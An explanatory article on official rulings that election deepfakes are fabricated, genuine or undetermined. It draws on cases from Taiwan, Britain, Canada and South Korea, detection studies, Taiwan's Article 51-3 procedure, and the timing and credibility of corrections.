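# Official authenticity rulings against deepfakes in election campaigns

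## What an official authenticity ruling is

An official authenticity ruling is a public finding by a state body that a recording is fabricated, genuine or undetermined. In election campaigns, most concern video or audio in which a candidate appears to say or do something damaging. The ruling may come from a police laboratory, a court, a security agency or an election body (the commission, court or office that runs or supervises a country's elections). Interest in such rulings has grown since generative AI, software that produces realistic sound and pictures on request, made it cheap to imitate a politician's voice or face.

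A case from Taiwan is a simple example of an official authenticity ruling. Before the January 2024 presidential election, a clip spread on social media in which William Lai, then vice president and the governing party's candidate, seemed to describe his opponents' parties as representatives of mainstream opinion. The investigation bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry announced that someone had altered the clip with deepfake technology, as the Taipei Times reported in *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam*. The announcement settled whether Lai had said the words, but the bureau was still investigating the rest of the case.

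### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. The term comes from pornography, where early users of the technology put celebrities' faces into sex videos. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, an early legal survey of the problem, broadened it to "the full range of hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video, and audio". No definition is generally accepted. Roth and Gotsis (2026), in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a paper for the parliament of New South Wales, define deepfakes by the use of AI, whereas Chesney and Citron's wording requires realism. Chesney and Citron's definition therefore covers a flawless forgery that an editor cut together by hand but not an AI cartoon of a minister as the grim reaper, and Roth and Gotsis's does the reverse.

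A forger can put a politician's face on another person's body, match the mouth to synthetic speech, transfer an actor's posture and gestures to the politician, or copy only the voice. Audio-only fakes give an examiner less evidence because they have no picture.

A cheapfake is a misleading recording made without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term (as "cheap fake") in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to make the point that successful deception never depended on machine learning. Their examples include lookalikes, slowed or sped-up footage, and real footage of one event relabelled as another. The distinction matters to officials making rulings because software that searches for traces of AI cannot show that an authentic video has a false caption. Legal powers can also be limited to AI-generated material. South Australia's 2024 offence, which Roth and Gotsis describe, covers artificially generated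 election advertisements that depict a simulated person, so a slowed-down video of a real candidate would seem to fall outside it.

It is also hard to tell whether some items are deepfakes or cheapfakes. In April 2026 the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which university and private-sector researchers started in 2023, held 2,201 political deepfakes and another 135 items that its compilers could not classify as either. Voters have little use for the distinction anyway, since they only need to know whether the candidate said the words attributed to them. An authenticity ruling can therefore concern a cheapfake as well as a deepfake.

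### What a ruling settles

The definition should include "undetermined" because it is often the honest answer. In 2023 a video circulated in Taiwan that purportedly showed Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. Police said they could not conclusively show that it was inauthentic, as Lin (2026) recounts in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) note many other disputes in which experts reached no definite conclusion in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*.

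A finding that a recording is fabricated doesn't establish whether anyone meant to deceive. In July 2026 a Taiwanese satirist released a video about contaminated cooking oil in which a voice very like President Lai's introduced itself as benzopyrene, a carcinogen. Lin reports that police analysts found signs of AI-generated audio. They were presumably right, but hardly any viewers can have believed the voice was really Lai's.

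An authenticity ruling does not settle whether what a politician says is true, since a recording of a candidate lying can be genuine. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, the United Kingdom's election regulator, drew a similar boundary when he said that it was not the Commission's job to arbitrate candidates' rival claims (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

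Official findings reach the public in five main forms. Under Taiwan's election law, a candidate may ask the police for a forensic examination and, if they confirm a deepfake, demand that platforms remove it. An election commission can issue an alert or publish its findings in a standing list. The British regulator plans to issue alerts for candidates within three hours of a fake's appearance, and India's commission keeps a *Myth vs Reality* register. An official can order a takedown, as in Singapore, where the Returning Officer, who conducts the election, may direct a social media service to remove a prohibited deepfake. A court can find a recording deceptive and forbid its circulation, as Brazil's electoral court does. California also allowed this in a 2024 law, but a federal judge has since permanently blocked the law on free-speech grounds. Security agencies can issue a joint statement,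 as US agencies did about fabricated videos shortly before the 2024 presidential election.

Some of these forms only imply a ruling. An order to remove a deepfake presupposes that the recording is one, but voters may never learn of the order or its grounds. An alert sent only to the candidate is not a ruling until somebody publishes it. A ruling also differs from a general warning. For example, US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations around the 2024 election, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Such reports alert the public to a danger, whereas a specific warning identifies a particular recording as fake.

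### Fact-checks, labels, takedowns and charges

Four other responses to a fake look like rulings, and officials and journalists sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

A fact-check is a correction by journalists or an independent organisation, and it has no legal force. In November 2026, three weeks before Taiwan's local elections, a video appeared to show Puma Shen, a candidate for mayor of Taipei, taking drugs. A Taiwanese fact-checking organisation identified it as a deepfake, as Radio Free Asia reported in *台北市长选举热战 查核组织揭AI深伪影片* (2026). A police laboratory might have reached the same conclusion by similar means, but fact-checkers cannot compel a platform to act, and no statute obliges them to take a case. They can also work when officials cannot. For example, the Taiwan FactCheck Center identified a fabricated recording of the presidential candidate Ko Wen-je that circulated in August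 2023, before the period in which a candidate could use the statutory route. The recording is one of three cases in the center's analysis *Seeing is not believing*.

A platform label is a mark on a post, or data inside the file, that a company adds to identify content as AI-generated. Schiff and colleagues note that labels work only if people recognise them and trust the provider, and if nobody can remove them. Even a perfect label only indicates how a file was made. A candidate's own advertisement may carry one because a designer used AI for the background, while a cheapfake of the same candidate, made without AI, carries none.

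A takedown is a platform's removal of a post, whether on an official's order, at someone's request or on its own initiative. A ruling and a takedown can each happen without the other. The satirical benzopyrene video stayed online after the police analysis, and platforms remove many posts on which no official has ruled. In its 2026 pilot, the British regulator did not remove posts itself. It could ask platforms to remove them, and a human analyst reviewed each suspected deepfake before any action, according to the Electoral Commission's announcement. A takedown limits further spread but gives no correction to people who have already seen the post.

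A recording can be fake without being criminal, because a criminal charge concerns a person and an offence, and the recording's authenticity is only one element of it. In October 2025 a fake video announced that George Freeman, a Conservative member of the British parliament, was defecting to the rival party Reform UK. Freeman went to the police, who told him that the video did not meet the legal test for a crime, as Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. An official who announces only that there will be no prosecution invites the public to conclude that the recording may be real, so a ruling on authenticity is better announced separately from a decision on prosecution.

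Charges also take longer. A man in Taiwan reposted a fake photograph of Shen on June 7, 2026, and prosecutors announced his deferred prosecution on October 12, according to the Taipei Times' *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026). That was quick because the man had admitted the act. Rangarajan expects the search for perpetrators to take weeks or months, if it succeeds at all. Taiwan's police describe forensic examination, removal and prosecution as separate steps. By November 2026 they had handled 219 deepfake cases and referred 176 people to prosecutors, as SETN reported in *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026). Those figures measure law enforcement, not how many voters learned in time that a recording was fake.

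### The chain from fake to vote

The arithmetic in later sections uses an invented example. Forty-eight hours before the polls open, an anonymous account posts a fake audio clip that sounds like a private phone call. In it, a candidate seems to admit that she has been buying votes.

The example is plausible. Chesney and Citron imagined a fake audio clip that appears to reveal a candidate's crime on the eve of an election. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a party leader surfaced during the election silence period, the hours or days before a vote when the law restricts campaigning or media coverage. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Who can you trust* explains that Meta's removal policy then covered deepfake video but not audio, and that the company later added audio.

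For an official ruling to help the candidate in the example, six things have to happen:

1. Somebody spots the clip and brings it to a body that can rule on it.
2. The body judges it correctly.
3. The body announces its finding early enough before the vote.
4. Voters who heard the clip also hear the ruling.
5. They believe the ruling.
6. Because they believe it, they return to the opinion of the candidate that they would otherwise have held.

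A ruling wins back only the voters who hear it, believe it and then return to the candidate, so the losses at each step multiply. In a hypothetical case, a clip turns 100 voters against a candidate. If 60 of them hear the ruling before they vote, 42 of those believe it, and half of the 42 return to her, she recovers 21 votes. If all 100 had heard the ruling and the other proportions were unchanged, she would have recovered 35. If the ruling had come after the polls closed, she would have recovered none, no matter how sound the forensic work was or how much voters trusted the body that issued it.

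A break at the second link is worse than a break elsewhere. If the clip is genuine and the police wrongly declare it fake (a false positive), then the more voters hear and trust the ruling, the more people an official body has misled. Officials who rule on the 48-hour clip therefore have a reason to wait as well as a reason to hurry. British ministers also have doubts about this link. Mortimer reports that they rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians on the ground that there is no "reliable" way of telling what is real online.

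Chesney and Citron describe one case in which the deception failed and another in which the correction did. Before the French presidential election of 2017, Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them, but they timed the release badly, which gave his team and the press long enough to expose the flaws. In the other case, forgers altered an image of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She had torn up a shooting target, and they made her appear to tear up the US Constitution. The forgery was poor, the original was in wide circulation, and journalists debunked the fake quickly, but many people still believed it. Detection, judgment and speed had all been adequate, so the problem was that some people never saw the correction or would not accept it.

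The last link is the easiest to overlook, because officials may reasonably think their job is done once they have persuaded the public that a clip is fake. False information tends to keep shaping people's judgments after they know it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A voter can accept that the candidate never made the call and still feel that she is somehow shady.

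The following sections cover, in order, the choice of recordings, forensic judgment, timing, what voters do with a ruling, and whom they believe. They then cover two problems that affect all of these steps: politicians who dispute real recordings, and the ruling body's independence from party politics.

The first of these problems arises when the candidate did make the call but, when the recording leaks, says that it is a deepfake. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a politician gains by falsely calling a genuine recording or report fake. They expected it to grow as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, and the incidents database already holds 13 genuine items that somebody had falsely called deepfakes. A ruling of "genuine" has to pass through the same six links, but the candidate does not need the police to agree with her. If they report that they cannot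 tell, she can keep denying the call until the polls close.

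## Deciding which fakes need a ruling

Before an official can rule on the 48-hour clip, somebody has to notice it among everything else that people post in the last days of a campaign. No official body can examine it all. Which recordings to examine depends partly on how many fakes there are and how many people see them.

### How common election deepfakes are

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between April 24 and April 29, 2025, the day after the federal election. They ran every image through a detector they had trained on more than five million real and synthetic pictures. It flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated, with rates of 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

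That comes to about 11,000 images in six days. If a forensic examiner needed an hour for each, a ruling body would need some 230 examiners working eight-hour days just to keep up with still images on three platforms.

On 1,220 images that the team had checked by hand, the detector recognised 99.2% of the genuine ones but only 77.9% of the fakes, so the researchers call their estimate of the share of fakes conservative. If the same error rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 6.6%. About one in eight flagged images would be genuine, because real pictures outnumber fakes so heavily that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

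Few of the flagged images needed a ruling. The researchers used a language model to sort them by apparent purpose and found that 49.4% were harmless political content, such as memes and satire, or not political. All deepfakes together drew 0.5% of the views on X, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. The accounts that posted the most deepfakes tended to have few followers.

Realistic fabrications, which imitate news photographs or real scenes, were less common than most other kinds but drew more views than openly defamatory or hateful images. Livernoche and colleagues suggest that such pictures can pass for genuine news and therefore spread further. They counted views and likes but did not ask viewers what they believed, so they did not test this explanation. Still, it gives a ruling body a reason to look for the few plausible fakes and ignore most of the rest.

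The study covered only still images in public posts, which is a serious gap for this purpose. It would not have included the fake phone call or anything people forwarded in private messages.

Surveys produce larger numbers. About a quarter of the British voters the Electoral Commission surveyed about the 2024 general election said they had seen or heard a deepfake. Just before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, the pollster Opinium asked voters a similar question for the think tank Demos, and 30% recalled a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a politician. Demos scaled this up to 16.5 million adults, as Cooke (2026) reported for The Independent.

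These figures are compatible with the Canadian ones. If deepfakes make up 0.5% of views, somebody who scrolls past a thousand election images will see five on average, one of them harmful. The survey answers also measure something different, because the 30% includes respondents who remember an obvious AI cartoon and excludes those who took a fake for real.

South Korea's official count of AI election fakes depends heavily on what its law forbids. Ahn (2026) reports in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* that the authorities detected 388 illegal AI election items around the 2024 general election and 10,510 around the 2025 presidential election. Some of this 27-fold increase may reflect more searching. South Korean law forbids anyone to make or spread synthetic sound, pictures or video that people cannot easily tell from the real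 thing in the 90 days before a vote. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won, according to 楊 (2026) in *涉Deepfake介選案 韓國警方突襲搜索慶尚南道廳*. An item can therefore be illegal even if almost nobody saw it, so the count is weak evidence of how many voters were misled.

For the local elections of June 3, 2026, South Korean police, prosecutors and the national election commission kept a joint task force of 596 people on standby. By the day after the vote, police had taken action against 4,191 people for election offences, according to Edaily's *후보 때리고, 조작영상으로 선거운동…선거사범 4191명 단속* (2026). That total covers offences ranging from violence against candidates to campaigning with manipulated video, so it cannot be compared with the 10,510. One deepfake scandal broke late in the campaign, as 楊 reports, but police did not search the provincial government offices of South Gyeongsang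 until June 9, after the vote. They were investigating allegations that the sitting governor had used civil servants to make and spread fake videos of his opponent.

### The British pilot

The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission has tried using software to narrow a flood of posts to a number that people can handle. Its pilot ran from April to June 2026 and covered the May 7 elections in England, Scotland and Wales. The Commission built it with the Accelerated Capability Environment, an innovation unit in the Home Office (the interior ministry). According to Arizona State University, the plan combined a deepfake detector, a tool for monitoring social media, and a store that would preserve flagged posts as evidence. The software gave each item a confidence score, and an analyst reviewed the items it flagged.

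In April the Commission promised to share its findings after the elections. Ball reported that the Commission's chief executive, Rangarajan, gave the main figures in October during a panel discussion at the Conservative Party conference.

| Stage | Items | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the AI analysed | about 3,000,000 | |
| Posts that it flagged for a human | 147 | 0.005% (1 in 20,400) |
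| Posts that staff found "really quite misleading" and referred | 10 | 6.8% (1 in 15) |

Overall, one post in 300,000 led to a referral to a social media company or the police. Rangarajan added that none of this material had much effect.

A commission probably does not need many analysts to handle the volume of work. The 147 flags averaged about two a day over the pilot, although they presumably bunched around polling day. If each took an analyst two hours, the total would be 294 hours, or about eight weeks' work for one person.

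The Commission aims to tell a candidate or party about a significant deepfake within three hours of its first appearance, because Rangarajan reckons that a post needs about that long to go viral. The three hours start when somebody posts the fake, not when the software finds it, and people post at night and at weekends. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which means at least five people on 37-hour contracts before allowing for leave. A commission with such a target therefore has to pay mostly for analysts to be available, and they will have little to do on most nights.

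The low number of flags also depends on how selective the software is. If only a tenth of the three million posts carried an image, a detector with the same error rate as the Canadian one would wrongly flag about 2,400 genuine pictures, far more than the 147 posts that reached British staff. The Commission's system must therefore have filtered the posts in some other way, perhaps by selecting those about candidates or voting, or by requiring a high confidence score. Analysts never see the posts that such a filter discards, so more seriously misleading posts may have circulated than the ten the pilot found.

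Mistakes are also more serious in the ruling than in the software's screening. If the software flags a genuine video, an analyst loses an hour, but if the Commission then publicly calls that video a deepfake, the Commission itself spreads misinformation. *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026), an article based on an interview with Rangarajan, raises this danger. A ruling body can accept many false alarms from its software as long as it has enough people to catch them.

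Rangarajan is not sure that his organisation should do this work at all. He told the October panel that others could monitor social media better, provided the Commission could use the results. The law created the Commission to deal with what he called "money and people", and the statutes it enforces date from 1983 and 2000.

### What a ruling body should take on

The subject of a fake is a better guide to whether it needs a ruling than whether it is illegal. Mortimer explains that, among deepfakes of politicians, only sexualised ones would be likely to break the Online Safety Act, the United Kingdom's main law on internet content. The target of any other fake can sue for defamation, but that is expensive and often means suing somebody anonymous. A British body that acted only on illegal fakes would therefore have almost nothing to do, while a South Korean body that pursued every illegal item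 would have had more than 10,000 cases in one election.

Election bodies have the strongest reason to respond to fakes about how to vote. If a synthetic voice says that polling has moved to Thursday, the body can correct the claim from its own records without examining the recording, and the correction helps voters of every party. The 2025 Irish video in which a presidential candidate appeared to withdraw is a similar case, since officials know who is on the ballot.

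Fakes of a candidate's words are harder to rule on. When a clip appears to catch a candidate making a racist remark, the election body has no record to check and must rely on forensic examination, with the candidate's denial as weak support. But the harm can be just as great, and a fact-checker may not be able to settle the matter either. The Commission included such fakes in its pilot and gave fake audio of offensive remarks as an example.

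That is wider than the principle Rangarajan stated in October, when he declined to arbitrate between candidates' rival claims and said the Commission should concentrate on statements that could undermine the administration of the election. Fake audio of a racist remark doesn't affect how an election is run. The better justification for including it is that authenticity is a question of fact, which officials can answer without deciding which candidate is right, whereas judging whether a party's tax plans add up would make them participants in the contest they supervise.

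This restraint leaves out most of what misleads voters. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, concluded that traditional political spin and misleading narratives on social media, rather than sophisticated deepfakes, defined the 2024 general election campaign. It was less selective than the Commission. Its software analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts, and its staff published about 217 verdicts, roughly one for every 660 items. Fact-checkers can cover ordinary campaign claims because they do not also have to run the election.

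Officials should usually leave satire alone, though the boundary is hard to draw. The South Korean wording covers only material that people cannot easily tell from the real thing. That works for cartoons, but less well for the Taiwanese cooking-oil video described earlier, which had a convincing voice and an obvious joke. Satire can also lose its context when somebody reposts a ten-second excerpt without the satirist's name. A sensible rule would be to ignore the original and rule on the excerpt if people start to treat it as real. The official finding could then say that the voice is synthetic and that the excerpt comes from a comedy video, which is more useful to a voter than the word "fake".

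### Canada's threshold

In 2019 Canada set up the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, a published set of rules for deciding when officials should warn the public during a campaign. It gave the decision to five senior civil servants: the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials of the justice, public safety and foreign ministries. They could make an announcement only if they judged that one incident, or several taken together, put the freedom or fairness of the vote at risk.

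The panel considers how far an incident undermines a free and fair election, whether it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* adds more practical factors, including the incident's reach and lifespan, whether the information is credible and new, whether it has already been debunked, and how close election day is. The list has no weights or cut-offs. Closeness to election day can count for or against a ruling, since it leaves journalists less time to expose a fake and officials less time to correct their own mistakes.

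The House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence of meeting #19 for Procedure and House Affairs* records how Nathalie Drouin, a member of the panel, explained the practice to MPs. Officials check whether a story is circulating widely and whether the media, non-profit groups or intelligence agencies have corrected it. They also look at whether voters learned the truth before casting their ballots. The panel decides by consensus, so it says nothing if its members are deadlocked. When an MP suggested that this gives each member a kind of veto, Drouin replied that total disagreement had never arisen.

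The panel has never made such an announcement. It made none in the 2019 or 2021 general elections, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, and none in 2025, according to the Canadian Press (2025).

The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections* has since replaced the protocol. It adds a sixth panel member from outside government but keeps the consensus rule and the high threshold. According to the directive, the threshold is high so that the panel does not itself become an obstacle to democratic debate. The directive does not apply to by-elections.

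The fake phone call would almost certainly fall short of this threshold unless the candidate led a national party. Canada's system suits an attack on the election as a whole, so a country that wants rulings on individual recordings needs a second, lower threshold. In 2025 the panel in effect created one by having officials hold weekly media briefings about incidents that did not justify an announcement, and by giving more detailed information to party representatives with security clearances. Drouin said this information could reach the parties within hours.

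### Publicity and silence

An official ruling can bring an obscure fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it. The Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* describes how the panel handled this risk in 2025. The panel's cases involved foreign influence campaigns rather than deepfake rulings, but the dilemma is the same.

In one case, an account linked to the Chinese state was spreading very popular articles about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, on the messaging service WeChat. The panel had officials name the operation publicly on April 7. An opposition MP later told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that he put the articles' reach at one to three million views, and complained that officials had described the articles misleadingly.

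At the same briefing, officials discussed a network of websites recirculating Russian state media. Few people were engaging with it, so the officials described the usual tactics without naming the network.

In the third case, officials changed their approach during the campaign. A hostile online operation targeted Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate for whose arrest the Chinese authorities had offered a reward. On March 31 officials discussed such repression in general without naming him, partly to protect his privacy and partly because engagement was low. They judged that details might spread the attack. Engagement stayed low, but incidents accumulated, and on April 21, a week before the vote, officials described the operation against Tay.

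These decisions show how officials weigh the danger of amplification, but not how great that danger is, because nobody can know what would have happened if they had named Tay three weeks earlier.

Suppose the invented phone call turns one listener in 20 against the candidate. If a ruling wins back 21 of every 100 lost voters, as in the earlier example, she regains about one vote for every 95 people who heard the clip. Now suppose news of the ruling also reaches 50,000 people who had never heard of the clip, and one in 1,000 of them turns against her even after learning it is fake. She loses 50 votes that way, so the ruling helps her only if the clip has reached more than about 4,800 people. If it has reached 2,000, she loses a net 29 votes because of the ruling, and if it has reached 200,000, she gains a net 2,050.

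The numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on how many newcomers the ruling puts off, which officials will seldom know. It also depends on the audience the clip would have reached by polling day without a ruling, not the audience it has when officials meet. A clip with 2,000 listeners that a celebrity has just reposted will probably reach more people than one with 2,000 listeners after a week. Officials should therefore watch how fast a fake is spreading as well as how many people it has reached. The Canadian image study suggests that most fakes will never reach a large audience, so silence is a reasonable starting point for an unremarkable one.

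Silence can also do harm, as it has in Canada. During the 2021 campaign the panel did not issue a warning about possible misinformation, partly because the material was likely to reach only the Chinese diaspora, an official told a later inquiry, according to CKOM. A small share of the national audience can be a large share of the voters in one district, so officials should measure reach among the people who can vote for the candidate concerned.

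Allegations of interference in the 2019 and 2021 elections later reached the press anyway through anonymous leaks, and led to calls for the inquiry. Morris Rosenberg, the former civil servant who reviewed the protocol after 2021, recommended looking at a lower threshold. He also found no agreement among politicians or security officials about how much to disclose, according to CTV News' *Officials split on when to report interference allegations to public, Rosenberg says*.

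The British approach of alerting the candidate privately keeps officials from amplifying a fake, but it lets someone with an interest in the election result decide whether to publicize it. A candidate may denounce an obscure fake because the attack wins sympathy, or ignore a damaging one because she hopes it will fade. The ruling body can examine a plausible fake as soon as it finds one, whether or not it intends to publish, so that a finding is ready if the clip starts to spread or a newspaper asks about it.

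## Establishing whether a recording is fake

Taiwanese law lets a candidate ask the police to examine whether a recording is fake. Taiwan also has two national agencies that can examine recordings and several experienced fact-checking organisations. Fakes appear regularly, but candidates have almost never used the legal procedure, partly because of how the law is written and partly because it is often hard to prove that a recording is fake.

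### What Article 51-3 allows

Taiwan's legislature added Article 51-3 to the Public Officials Election and Recall Act in May 2023, along with a matching article in the law on presidential elections. The current text, in Taipei City Government's *公職人員選舉罷免法* (2026), lets candidates, prospective candidates, officials facing a recall vote and the lead proposer of a recall request an examination of sound or images of themselves. They can apply only between the official election notice and the day before the vote. The applicant fills in a form, pays a fee and sends the recording to the police. Newspapers and voters cannot apply, and a candidate cannot apply about a recording of a rival or a spouse.

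The police then have to decide whether the recording meets the Act's definition of a deepfake. Under that definition, someone must have used computer synthesis or another technical method to show the person saying or doing something they did not, and the result must be convincing enough for others to take it as real. "Another technical method" seems broad enough to include a video spliced by hand.

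If the police confirm that a recording is a deepfake, the candidate sends the police report and a written request to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission. Within two days of receiving the request, a broadcaster must stop airing the material, and a platform must restrict access to it or remove it. Both must also keep the recording, the usage logs and the details of whoever paid for its publication for six months, or longer if the case goes to court.

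A company that fails to act on the request faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (roughly US$6,000 to US$300,000), which the authorities can impose repeatedly. Under a different article, spreading falsehoods to make a candidate win or lose carries up to five years in prison, or up to seven if the offender uses a deepfake of the candidate. Doing it for profit raises the maximum by half. The Supreme Prosecutors Office's *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究*, a guide for handling such cases, points out that a person who had reasonable grounds to believe a false story lacks the necessary intent.

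Article 51-3 itself sets a deadline for platforms but not for the police, and it leaves the details of the procedure to the Interior Ministry. It doesn't require anybody to publish the result. The police report goes to the applicant, who will presumably publicise it if it helps her but can keep quiet if the examiners find no sign of fabrication. The procedure was designed to get fakes removed, and it produces a public authenticity ruling only incidentally, if at all.

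### Three years without a request

After Lin pressed for the figure, the Central Election Commission confirmed that it had received no removal requests under the article by May 2026. The Taiwanese press reported the same in late September. The commission can count only removal requests, because the law requires candidates to send it copies of nothing else. Its count would miss a candidate who paid for an examination and then went no further, but no one had completed the procedure.

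Lin partly blames the law's narrow scope. Much of the material that damages candidates appears outside the statutory period, which usually opens between 40 and 120 days before a vote. The fake recording of Ko Wen-je, for example, reached several news organisations by email in mid-August 2023, five months before the vote. The 58-second clip supposedly came from an internal meeting of Ko's party, and in it a voice like Ko's made disjointed remarks about payments to people who turned out for Lai in the United States. Ko's party immediately called the clip fake and reported it to the police. On August 25 the justice ministry's Investigation Bureau announced the results from its detection software, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023).

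So an official body examined the recording and announced a finding although Article 51-3 did not apply. The same bureau ruled publicly on the altered clip of Lai, and the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau analysed the cooking-oil satire in 2026, again without an application under the article. The figure of zero therefore counts only how often candidates used this procedure, and Taiwanese officials do rule on deepfakes outside it.

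Candidates may also have ignored the procedure, even when it was open to them, because they had better options. Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026) reports prosecutors' view that the person depicted is mainly responsible for getting a fake removed and must pay for the examination. If a candidate files a criminal complaint instead, investigators can seize phones and identify the poster, and she does not pay for the investigation. Platforms can also remove a post under their own rules without a police report. This explanation is a guess, because no one has surveyed candidates about their reasons.

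Lin's other main objection is that the law has no objective standard for when a recording is convincing enough to deceive, and leaves that judgment to the police rather than a court. A laboratory can find that a voice is synthetic, but an examiner can't tell from the audio whether viewers would believe that the president had introduced himself as a carcinogen. When the police judge both questions, they are also ruling on satire.

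### The hotel video

The police have also struggled with the purely technical question of whether a recording is fake, as with the hotel video of Cheng Wen-tsan. It circulated in October 2023 along with other footage that purportedly showed him with a woman.

Journalists at the Taiwanese magazine Mirror Weekly compared the footage themselves. According to a volunteer's summary on Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking site, they brightened the pictures and concluded that the two videos showed at least three different men and two different women, and that the videos had been edited. In a scene beside a car, they estimated the man's resemblance to Cheng at under 50% and decided he was probably someone else. They could not tell whether anyone had used deepfake technology. Cheng sued the Facebook page that had spread the footage.

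This is second-hand evidence from a magazine, not a forensic report, but it separates three questions that a single verdict of "fake" or "real" would combine: whether somebody had cut the footage, whether any of it was generated with AI, and whether the man was Cheng. The journalists answered the first with some confidence, left the second open, and gave only a tentative answer to the third, which voters cared about most.

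A resemblance score of under 50% does not mean that the odds are against the man being Cheng. To estimate those odds, an examiner would need to know how often the method gives such a low score to two pictures of the same person in bad light, and how often it does so for pictures of two strangers. Software that reports a probability of fabrication raises the same problem.

### The local elections of November 2026

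On June 3, 2026, Taiwan's acting prosecutor general, Hsu Hsi-hsiang, ordered every district prosecutors' office to set up a centre for major disinformation cases before the local elections of November 28. The Taipei office took on deepfake cases of national importance. Central News Agency reports that the centres could issue press statements to correct a fake, ask platforms to remove it, or have the police get a website's address blocked in Taiwan. The Taipei office also opened a direct line to the Investigation Bureau and the Criminal Investigation Bureau, according to Washinmura's *Taipei District Prosecutors Office Establishes National Deepfake Disinformation Processing Center* (2026).

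This let officials act without an application from the candidate, but it is legally weaker. The Supreme Prosecutors Office explains that when the police report a fake on their own initiative, the platform decides under its own rules. Only the candidate's request, with the police report attached, starts the two-day deadline.

The centres could coordinate examinations, but two national bureaus still had to do most of them. *Concerns Over AI Deepfake Detection Capacity Ahead of Taiwan Elections*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports a warning from legislator Hsu Hsin-ying that forensic tools were concentrated at the national level and that local police could not handle a surge of cases. Taipei's police had the fact-checking organisation MyGoPen teach officers to recognise AI-generated images and use open-source search tools, ETtoday's *AI發展迅速「深偽技術」日趨普遍* (2026) reported in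 June. Such training can help officers spot obvious fakes, but it doesn't replace a laboratory. Chew's *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026) reports that police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by November 16, and that the number had risen quickly since October. That category includes invented polls and impersonated agencies as well as deepfakes.

Two fakes of Puma Shen, the governing party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, tested these arrangements. One was an audio clip, much like the invented phone call, in which a voice very like Shen's admitted taking kickbacks on American arms purchases through Kuma Academy, a civil-defence training organisation he helped found. The captions suggested it was a private recording. Shortly after midnight on October 30, a man in Taoyuan, a city near Taipei, found the clip on a Facebook page and reposted it on Threads.

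By noon the interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, was urging candidates to send such material to the police to examine, and promising to have it removed within two days if the police confirmed it was fake. Shen said he had already taken legal action, according to SETN's *深偽音檔抹黑沈伯洋！劉世芳喊話送警方鑑識系統* (2026). Investigators detained the man the same day, and a court released him that evening on bail of NT$100,000, according to SETN's *快訊／捏造沈伯洋「吸毒收回扣」！中壢男遭拘提 桃院裁定10萬交保* (2026).

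Prosecutors charged the man on November 19 and announced the charge the next day, eight days before the vote. Their statement called the recording a deepfake, which amounted to an official finding, but it came three weeks after the clip appeared. *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年* (詹, 2026) describes how investigators traced the account and what they accused the man of, but does not mention a laboratory examination or an application under Article 51-3. Within a day, officials identified who had posted the clip, but voters had no published explanation of how anyone knew the voice was synthetic.

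The other fake was the 23-second drug video, in which a dazed man resembling Shen breathes out white smoke. The research director of Fact Link, a fact-checking organisation, told Radio Free Asia that the man had not looked much like Shen to begin with. Her team found the original, a clip by a Chinese internet user, and showed that the background and small details matched. Somebody had swapped the face and made minor adjustments with AI. Hsu Chih-chung, a specialist in image detection at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, confirmed that AI had generated part of the video.

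Radio Free Asia's report does not mention how long the check took. It also mentions no police finding, and neither does *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the BBC and the Taiwanese news site The Reporter. That investigation counted more than 500 fake videos, with tens of millions of views in total, by a network with links to China, and identified the drug video as the most widely spread. Shen denied it and sued. So for the most prominent deepfake of the campaign, the public explanation came from a fact-checking organisation and a professor. The election commission did run advertisements warning voters about deepfakes in general, and Meta removed nearly 2,700 accounts that the government had reported.

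During South Korea's 2025 presidential election, the National Forensic Service used a deepfake analysis model to detect small discrepancies in candidates' voices and passed clear findings to investigators, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes* (2025). In the first half of that year, it analysed 15 cases and supported the election commission's deletion of more than 10,000 illegal items, so very few of those items can have had a full individual examination.

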